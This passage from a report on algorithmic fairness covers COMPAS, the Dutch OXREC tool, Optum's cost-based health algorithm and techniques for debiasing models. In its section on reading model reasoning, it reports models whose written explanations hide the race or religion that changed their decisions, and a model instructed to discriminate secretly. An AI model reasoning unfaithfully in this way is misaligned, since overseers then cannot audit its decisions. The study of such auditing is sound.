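Nothing in ProPublica's analysis suggests that Northpointe or Broward County wanted to jail more Black defendants than their risk justified. Northpointe may not have known about the gap in false positives before 2016. It had checked whether COMPAS ranked people equally well within each race, and found accuracy of 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants, but that check can't reveal a gap in error rates at a particular cut-off.

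A 2006 study of a rival tool had already found that it wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white people. The study recommended that prisons and probation agencies run the same simple check on their own scores, but few seem to have done so. The gap may have gone unnoticed because hardly anyone looked for it. Sarah Desmarais, who reviewed American studies of 19 risk tools in 2013, told ProPublica that she couldn't find any substantial set of studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

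After ProPublica published its results, Northpointe knew about the gap in error rates. By defending the tool, it chose to accept that gap in order to keep a label that meant about the same for each race. The choice was reasonable for a company whose customers need to interpret the label. A court that kept using the same cut-offs to detain people also accepted the gap, and it had more power than Northpointe to reduce the harm.

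### Applying the tests to base rates and arrests

COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 24 percentage points. A perfect predictor of new arrests would have labelled 51% and 39% as higher risk, a gap of 12 points. So about half of the gap came from prediction errors, and the rest reflected the difference in recorded arrests. This is only a rough estimate because a data mistake inflated the recidivism rate.

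| Mechanism | Would a perfect optimizer keep the gap? | Does the objective match the stated goal? | Would the deployer change it? | Is there an ignored claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | It would remove the gap in error rates but keep part of the gap in labels | Yes, if the court wants to predict arrests | Unclear; the developer defended it | Yes, from people in jail who would not have reoffended, if a milder measure would have worked |
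| Arrest as the label | Yes | No, if the court wants to predict crimes | Perhaps, if it had a better label | Yes, from people whose group the police arrest more readily |

Northpointe's critics and defenders were mostly arguing about the mechanism in the first row. No other objective would have given both sides everything they wanted, so it is misleading to say COMPAS failed because its designers overlooked a fair one. The designers could have made the tool more accurate or chosen a different balance of errors. If a court understands the trade-off and keeps detaining people by the same cut-offs, that is a specification success, although people who could safely have gone home may still have a strong complaint against the court.

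Using arrests as the label is an outer alignment failure, because the written objective differs from what courts want to know. This failure is unusual because the tools' makers and users have known about it for years and can't easily fix it. A court without a better label can still decide not to use the score, or not to jail anyone because of it. If the court knows how unreliable the label is and still detains people based on the score, it has accepted the consequences.

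### OXREC in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, including on conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Since 2018 it has used OXREC, a tool developed by researchers at Oxford, to predict reoffending. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, according to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid).

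The full report, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes a more ordinary failure than those in the COMPAS dispute. Programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else. In the formula for predicting general reoffending, they had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered drug users' risk scores. Both mistakes dated from 2018. The correct formulas were public, so anyone at the service could have compared them with the code.

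Other problems came from how the service adapted the tool. The Oxford researchers had built OXREC from records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also used it for suspects and for people who had never been to prison. Eleven of OXREC's 13 variables had different definitions in the Netherlands. For example, the Dutch version counted volunteering and looking after one's children as work. On the measure used for the sepsis model, OXREC scored 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Netherlands. The Dutch version also treated everybody as if they had no severe mental illness, which made people with psychosis seem less likely to reoffend.

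Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid simulated the effects of these problems using every possible combination of answers. OXREC put 14.4% of the simulated cases in too low a category for general reoffending and 6.7% in too high a category. These percentages don't show how many real people were misclassified, and the inspectorate didn't investigate how often the errors changed the service's advice or a judge's decision. A response quoted by NL Times attributed the flawed predictions to software errors. This is true of the swapped formulas, but the simulation also included problems with how the service had adapted the tool.

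The swapped formulas are an alignment failure by almost any standard. The program ran a different calculation from the one the service wanted, which helped neither the public nor the people being assessed. Correcting the program would fix the error without anyone having to decide what fairness requires.

OXREC's use of income and neighbourhood scores is harder to judge. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that both could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers such variables unlawful unless an agency can justify them and takes extra precautions, which the service had not done.

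The service had received a warning about ethnic profiling. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* announced an article by Gijs van Dijck, a law professor there, who examined the tool in 2020 and raised this danger. The service decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or reduce it. It may have sincerely believed this, but it had a specific reason to check and the records to do so, and by choosing not to, it accepted any gap that may exist.

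The service suspended OXREC in February 2026 and plans to resume using it once it has fixed the errors, according to the government's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). In March, the junior justice minister, Van Bruggen, answered questions about the tool in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), saying that income and neighbourhood do correlate with reoffending and that leaving out such factors could make predictions less realistic. The service would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified distinctions between people. It was studying this, and the government expected to update parliament in the autumn.

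Van Bruggen also said there were no known cases in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy punishment. This is weak reassurance, because the inspectorate hadn't traced the scores' effects on advice or sentences. Staff may also have relied heavily on the scores, since they were told in an internal podcast that their own judgment without OXREC was no better than flipping a coin.

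The inspectorate recommends retraining OXREC without the variable for migration background, but this could make the possible discrimination worse. The original Swedish formula included that variable. The Dutch version doesn't ask about migration background, and instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight that the Swedish formula gave to migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. The inspectorate objects that this distorts individual predictions, and considers retraining the proper way to remove a variable. But the original weights for income and neighbourhood came from a model that also included migration background. If migration background helps predict reoffending in the Dutch records, a model trained without it will probably give more weight to income and neighbourhood. Retraining could therefore make OXREC more accurate while strengthening the two proxies that the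 inspectorate warned about.

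## Techniques that correct the model

Retraining OXREC would mean calculating new weights from the records. Other techniques change how a finished model behaves. Developers and employers can give the model instructions, edit its internal calculations, train it further or monitor the reasoning it writes out.

These techniques could have prevented a case of discrimination only if the model was at fault, meaning that a better model would have treated people more equally at the same task. Researchers developed most of them for language models. A typical credit scorecard multiplies facts about an applicant by fixed weights and adds up the results, so it can't follow an instruction and has no reasoning to read. Employers already use language models to screen applicants, but Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge in their study of lending that lenders don't normally use them to decide on loans.

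### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest technique is to add a one-sentence instruction to the prompt, which closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap in the mortgage experiment. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's.

Researchers gave models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple tests, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

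The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in interview rates was about 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

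The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page seemed a likely cause, but deleting those phrases left gaps of about the same size. Selective hiring may partly reveal an existing bias. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and it adds a tenth of a standard deviation to one group's scores. If it accepts 98% of candidates, this raises the group's acceptance rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If it accepts only 10%, the increase is about 1.9 points. An audit in which the model accepts nearly everyone can therefore miss a bias that matters to an employer with few openings. This can explain the effect of the company details only if they also made the models accept fewer candidates.

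*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several debiasing prompts on other tasks and found none that worked consistently across models. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they can still be biased. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), six recent models all favoured candidates from marginalised groups when choosing whom to hire. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt much more strongly, and an instruction about race wouldn't address that.

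Like a lender, an employer that relies on an instruction needs to repeat its tests even when only the company description or the number of places changes.

### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks instead change the calculations inside the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Some concepts, including race, correspond to a direction, which is a particular way of changing these numbers together. Moving the activations along the race direction makes them more typical of text about white people or of text about Black people, depending on which way they are moved.

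The method repeats four steps at every layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of each race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to a length of one. This gives the direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint, b.
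4. When the model reads a new application, move its activations, v, along u until they reach the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of the activations v along the direction u. If the white average is at 4 and the Black average is at 2, the midpoint is 3. Activations at 3.8 move down by 0.8 and activations at 2.1 move up by 0.9, so both end up at 3. The edit doesn't change the parts of the activations at right angles to u, which ideally include the model's information about the candidate's skills. The researchers applied the same steps to sex.

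In tests on four models with downloadable weights, the edit left gaps that were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The directions came from invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, including ones where the only hint of race was a college such as Howard or Morehouse.

The edit lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An earlier version, which moved the activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

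Cook and Kazinnik used a related method on mortgage decisions, pushing the activations in a direction that counteracts race. It reduced the gap in loan terms by 33% on average and by up to 70%. That is a weaker result, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Editing also seems easier to defend legally than a separate cut-off for each race, because every applicant's data goes through the same operation. But it requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model can't do it, although the developer could. Somebody also has to decide which traits to neutralize. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, so their results don't show whether the edit would work for age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday lawsuit.

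### Training on ratings and written principles

Developers can also try to remove bias during post-training, before any employer uses the model. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces much of this human judgement with written principles. The model uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and an AI system then judges which of two answers follows them better. A principle might forbid judging people by their race.

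Both methods are good at catching prejudice that shows in a single answer, such as an insult. A gap in hiring recommendations is harder to catch, because a rater who reads one recommendation can't see that the model would have written something else if the candidate had a different name. To penalize the gap, the developer would have to compare answers about matched candidates.

The audits of hiring models left open whether post-training had caused the newer models to favour women and Black candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. They invented candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright. Their estimates imply roughly these changes:

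| Comparison between otherwise identical candidates | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected, relative to men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates selected, relative to white | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates selected, relative to non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

This is good evidence that post-training produced most of the lean. The models already slightly favoured women and Black people before post-training, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that post-training overcorrected an earlier prejudice against them.

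Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications, so their smaller penalty for disability didn't make them fairer in any useful sense. Post-training made qualifications count about 3.4 to 4.5 times as much and disability about 2.5 times as much. Disability therefore mattered less relative to qualifications, but disabled candidates faced a larger penalty than before. That penalty was still much smaller than the one from human employers, who gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses in past experiments.

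Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain why disabled candidates fared worst. They examined Olmo 3, a model whose full training data is public. In the safety portion of that data, texts that argued for equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. The explanation is plausible, but they could examine the data of only one model family.

The effect of post-training on older applicants also varies by model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training roughly doubled the penalty for candidates over 40 in GLM 4, created one in Granite 4, and halved it in Falcon H1. In Gemma 3, post-training removed a penalty against Black candidates.

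### Side effects of training against bias

A model can learn to reject openly racist statements without losing the associations behind them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly whether "black" went with guilt, weapons or negative words, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% after.

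They then asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Random pairing would link "black" with the worse word half the time. The earlier version did so 64.1% of the time, and the post-trained version 91.4%.

The researchers looked for the cause in a smaller Llama model. After post-training, it mostly represented "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racism probably had no effect on its answers. Training it further to represent the words as races reduced its biased pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%.

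This can be reconciled with Karvonen and Marks, who reduced bias by removing information about race, because the tasks are different. In the word test, the model has to recognize that the question concerns race before it can apply what it learned about racism. In the résumé test, it already recognizes the candidate's race and bases its decision partly on that.

The word test is also weak evidence about hiring or lending. A model that processes "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" for reasons unrelated to people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model's biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the level expected by chance.

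Training against one bias can also make another worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to answer questions about gender without stereotypes, then tested them on other traits. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's preferences without a second model. For each question x, the developer supplies a preferred answer, y₊, and a rejected one, y₋. Training lowers

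−log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer now, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. The quantity falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Half the questions were ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and a preschool with a female teacher, and asks who is a good teacher. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half gave enough information to choose.

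Average accuracy across all the questions improved on every trait in all three models. But accuracy on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell by 11.0 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 14.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's average for that trait still rose because its accuracy on the clear questions improved by 20 points. The model may have become more likely to name somebody, which helps when the facts point to one person and hurts when they don't.

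The ambiguous questions are more like hiring decisions, because an employer rarely has all the facts. A developer that trained a model against racial bias and then measured only racial bias, or only average bias across groups, could miss new harm to disabled or older applicants.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex.

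*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such unstated influences. A language model reads sample applications and suggests details that might affect decisions. For each detail, it writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without. The model under test decides on both, and a statistical test checks whether the detail pushes its decisions in one direction. Another model checks whether the written reasoning cites the detail as a reason. The researchers count a detail that shifts decisions as an unstated influence if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

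Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model didn't cite religion in its reasoning. In one version, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and in the other, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

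Most of the unstated influences in hiring had effects of 3 to 5 points. Those concerning race or sex all favoured minority candidates or women. In loan decisions, two Gemma models favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, by 3.3 to 4.8 points. Proficiency in English may be a proxy for national origin, and an auditor who tested only names might not have thought to check it.

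Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open, mentioning one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes treated demographics as a reason to admit a student and sometimes called them irrelevant. Such openness makes a model easier to audit, but its decisions can still be unfair.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by telling a model to discriminate secretly, and the method found 85% of the planted biases. It can't find an influence that no person or model has suggested. It also doesn't show whether an influence is wrong, since some unstated factors may be legitimate reasons for a decision.

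Reasoning can also be used to correct decisions, if the bias appears in it. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, had a small Llama model predict reoffending from the records that ProPublica collected on COMPAS. For each defendant, the model wrote 32 separate lines of reasoning. A second model scored every step for fairness, and each line's vote counted in proportion to

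exp(r/τ),

where r is the line's average fairness score and τ, set at 0.2, controls how much fairness matters. In one case, a line that cited the defendant's race and predicted high risk scored 0.699. Another, which relied on his lack of previous charges and predicted low risk, scored 0.931, so its vote counted about 3.2 times as much.

The method reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. It was sometimes wrong about individual cases. For example, it gave nearly identical scores to one line that mentioned a racial stereotype but didn't use it in the decision, and to another that did. It also can't penalize a bias when the model leaves it out of its reasoning, as Claude did.

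The theorem about risk scores still applies. More equal error rates may have made a high-risk label less reliable for one group than for the other, but Hall and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Equal decisions, with race still inside the model

A model can treat groups equally and still represent their race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and these favored each group about equally often.

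The difference between the groups' average activations grew from almost nothing in the model's first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed their activations in the direction typical of Black names. A strong push in the middle layers changed nearly all the approvals to denials. The opposite push on applications with Black names had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, the opposite push had the larger effect.

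These pushes were up to 40 times the average difference between the groups, and no ordinary application would produce one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model wronged any applicant. A fair loan officer also notices names, and applicants can only demand that the names don't affect the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found equal hiring rates in models that still distinguished between groups internally.

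The internal signal matters for how long the equality will last. If later layers keep race from affecting the answer, a new prompt or further training could weaken that protection without anyone intending it. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate again.

### Which cases could these techniques have prevented?

In lending, techniques that correct the model could probably have prevented the unequal decisions of a language model that reacts to an applicant's race. The lender should first keep race and names out of the prompt, then test the model on matched applications and edit it if a gap remains. These techniques would have little effect on the other causes of unequal lending. A pricing model that identifies people who won't compare offers works as intended, and so does a more accurate model for predicting default, unless it infers race.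 A model that misjudges reliable borrowers with thin credit files is wrong, but editing it can't add repayments that the files don't record.

Removing everything that correlates with race from a scorecard would usually remove useful information too. Without distance from work, for example, the turnover model would predict less accurately who will quit. Removing such information changes the objective, and the employer would have to want that change.

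**Hiring.** These techniques best suit a language model that changes its decision because of a name when the employer wants only the strongest candidates. The evidence is better for editing the model than for instructing it, at least for the traits researchers have tested. A thorough edit of Amazon's tool might have narrowed the gap between men and women by removing clues to sex that its engineers missed. But the tool would still have predicted whom the old recruiters would choose, and retraining it on their decisions could have brought the gap back. Nobody outside Workday knows enough about its tools or their effects to say whether these techniques would help.

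**Recidivism.** These techniques would have done little about COMPAS, which calculated a score from a questionnaire. The experiment by Hall and colleagues used the same defendants' records but a different model, so it doesn't show that anyone could have corrected COMPAS. Editing a model doesn't change the groups' recorded rearrest rates or reveal the crimes that police never solved. OXREC's swapped formulas were a fault in the program, but correcting them needs no special technique.

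## Techniques that change the objective

Making a model more accurate doesn't help people whom its objective harms. Helping them requires changing what the model predicts, restricting the mistakes it can make, or no longer using it. The mathematics is often simple, but only the people who control a system can make these changes, so they have to want to or be forced to.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

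Many American hospitals run programmes that give very ill patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies its maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students.

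The researchers had records from one large hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software used each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to calculate a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider others whose scores were above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

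The cause was the label Optum had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care the next year. The model predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

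Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then each receive $8,000 of care, so a system that measures illness by predicted cost would rate them as equally ill even if its predictions were perfect.

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. These were the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

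| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. The share of Black patients was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, which was much harder to reach because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model knows in advance.

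The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the study reports only a plan to include such improvements in a later version.

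### Why this was an honest mistake

The software's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but its model found expensive patients, so the written objective was wrong. Nothing in the study suggests that anybody wanted the racial gap. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies used cost in the same way, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. When outsiders reported the problem, the manufacturer confirmed it and helped look for a solution. Of the cases here, this is therefore the clearest outer alignment failure that the makers didn't intend.

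Hospitals also wanted the programme to save money, and they might save most on patients with high future costs. But these programmes mainly prevent crises that lead to emergency care, and even a model trained to predict the cost of that care selected more Black patients than one trained to predict total cost.

In a statement that Morse quotes, Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said the researchers had confirmed that the model predicted cost well, and that hospitals should combine the score with a doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model did predict cost well, but that is no defence if the hospital wanted to find illness. In the study, doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if it had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health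 at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A hospital that had read the study and still selected patients by cost alone would have accepted the gap. Developers also have less excuse for missing such a problem now. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the less biased label in these data using a sample of 1,024 patients.

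### When nobody has a better label

Hospitals already had diagnoses and test results they could use instead of cost. Amazon had no comparable record of applicants' ability. It could have predicted supervisors' ratings, but those exist only for people it hired, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that they can also be biased. Courts have no record of unreported crimes.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that removing an input can help when the label can't be changed. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime was more likely to lead to an arrest. They are therefore less likely to commit another crime, but may be more likely to be arrested again.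 If so, a model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will raise their score when it should lower it.

The general rule is to leave out an input if, among people whose other inputs are the same, it is linked with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Developers can measure the link with the label, but they usually have to guess the link with the true outcome. In a simulation of reoffending by 25,918 people arrested for felonies, removing neighbourhood as an input improved predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others.

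They could test the idea more directly on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which included patients' later health. A model trained to predict cost identified more people with serious health needs, and more Black patients, when it did not use past costs and demographics. The same reasoning could apply to OXREC's neighbourhood score if police attention affects who gets caught. The Dutch government warned that removing such factors could make predictions less realistic, but this may then be true only for predictions of recorded reoffending, not actual reoffending.

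### Equalizing the mistakes

Another technique keeps the label but restricts how the model's mistakes fall on different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalized odds. For a loan, it requires

P(approve | group A, y) = P(approve | group B, y),

both when y means that the person would repay and when it means that they would default. In other words, the false positive and false negative rates must be the same in both groups. To achieve this, the method takes a finished model's decision and the person's group, then changes some decisions, at random if necessary. It chooses the changes that cost the deployer least.

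Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group would repay. In group A, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Group B has thinner credit files, so the rates are 70% and 30%. The model makes 900 correct decisions about group A and 700 about group B.

The method can't make the decisions about group B more accurate, because it uses no new information about anyone. If mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections cost the lender the same, the cheapest solution is to reverse a randomly chosen quarter of the decisions about group A. This equalizes the two groups' rates at 70% and 30% without helping anybody in group B, and it reduces the lender's correct decisions from 1,600 to 1,400.

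A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. The lender could meet it by rejecting two in nine of the people it would have approved in group A, leaving about 1,511 correct decisions. Or it could raise the chance for group B's repayers to 90% by approving two-thirds of the people it would have rejected in that group, which would add 100 good loans and about 233 bad ones.

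Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the deployer bear the losses from poor predictions. A lender that loses money because its information about group B is bad has a reason to collect better information, but only if somebody makes it follow the standard. In the first solution, 100 reliable borrowers in group A are also worse off, because they lose their loans.

The standard also depends on the label, so it doesn't stop a model from preserving a bias in the recorded outcomes (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018). In courts, the standard is also subject to the trade-off between equal error rates and equally reliable labels. Because the method uses each person's group to decide about them, an American lender that applied it by race would risk a disparate treatment claim.

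### When to count the cost of a mistake

A developer who considers some mistakes worse than others can build that judgment into training or adjust the model's predictions afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Training the model with a penalty 99 times as large for missed cases worked less well than training it normally and applying the weight later. The second approach's average loss, measured with the weighted penalty, was 7% lower. It was also lower in the researchers' six other comparisons, which covered other chest conditions and everyday images.

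The explanation is that a heavy weight can leave a model with little to gain from learning. If a patient's true chance of pneumonia is q, the prediction that minimizes the weighted penalty is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

With the weight, the best prediction is 92% for a patient whose true chance is 10%, and 99% for a patient whose true chance is 50%. Because these predictions are so close, training does little to separate the two patients. A model trained without the weight learns to tell them apart, and a doctor can then decide how much risk to tolerate.

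The improvement was smaller for actual classifications than for the weighted penalty, and for two of the chest conditions there was none on average. The experiments didn't compare groups of people, so they can't show how much this matters for discrimination. Autor and colleagues do connect the result with earlier fairness research, which found it better to train a model without constraints and adjust its decisions later. For an American lender, following that advice would again raise the legal problem with equalized odds.

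### Searching for a fairer model that works as well

A legally safer option for lenders is to choose among models that have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that this variety, which researchers call multiplicity, means a lender doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Suppose two equally accurate models each reject 100 people who would have repaid. If 70 of them belong to group B under the first model and 50 under the second, the lender can switch to the second without losing accuracy.

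To find such a model, a lender trains many candidates and chooses the one that minimizes

D(f), subject to L(f) ≤ L\* + ε.

D(f) is the gap between groups under model f, L(f) is the model's error, L\* is the lowest error found, and ε is the extra error the lender will tolerate. Even if ε is zero, the lender has changed its objective, because it now uses fairness to choose between models it would otherwise value equally.

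The law doesn't specify ε. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have asked for both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective" alternatives. Lenders may also object that another search could always find something better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers statistical tools to address this objection by showing that a search has gone far enough. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending as its example and recommends comparing different types of model as well as different versions of one type.

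For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about what lenders do in practice. Every interviewee who worked for a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Most reported searching for fairer models by removing one input at a time and retraining. Only a few described training thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

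Even when a fairer model was available, a lender's executives could decide it wasn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One interviewee said modellers would treat a difference of 0.000001 in accuracy as meaningful. Another asked why lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but wouldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

Fear of disparate-treatment claims also made the searches worse. Many lenders didn't let the people who built a model see data on race, or even the results of the bias tests. An engineer described modellers being told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

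Interviewees said lenders did this work mainly because of regulators' routine examinations, and they worried less about private lawsuits. One said that "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". The interviews took place before the 2026 credit rule removed disparate impact from the federal regulation. Lenders can still search for fairer models, but those that did so only to satisfy examiners now have less reason to. Black and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, and the interviews can't show how much the searches reduced disparities.

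### Machines that question their instructions

A lender has to suspect a problem before it searches for a better model, but AI safety researchers have proposed machines that would allow for mistakes in their objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and doesn't think to include lava in the reward. A robot that follows the reward exactly as written may drive straight through lava.

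Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what she wanted. The robot considers many possible goals and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each one is:

P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w\*, M) × P(w\*).

Here w is the written reward, w\* is a goal the designer might have, and M is the environment she had in mind. A goal is more plausible if the written reward would have served it well in that environment. Because M contained no lava, a designer who hated lava and one who didn't care about it could have written the same reward. The robot therefore can't tell whether its designer hates lava, so a cautious robot goes around it. In a simulated world of this kind, a robot using the method avoided lava even when the designer had given it no category for lava.

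In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first. The machine keeps learning about the goal from what the person does, and the person can act in ways that teach the machine.

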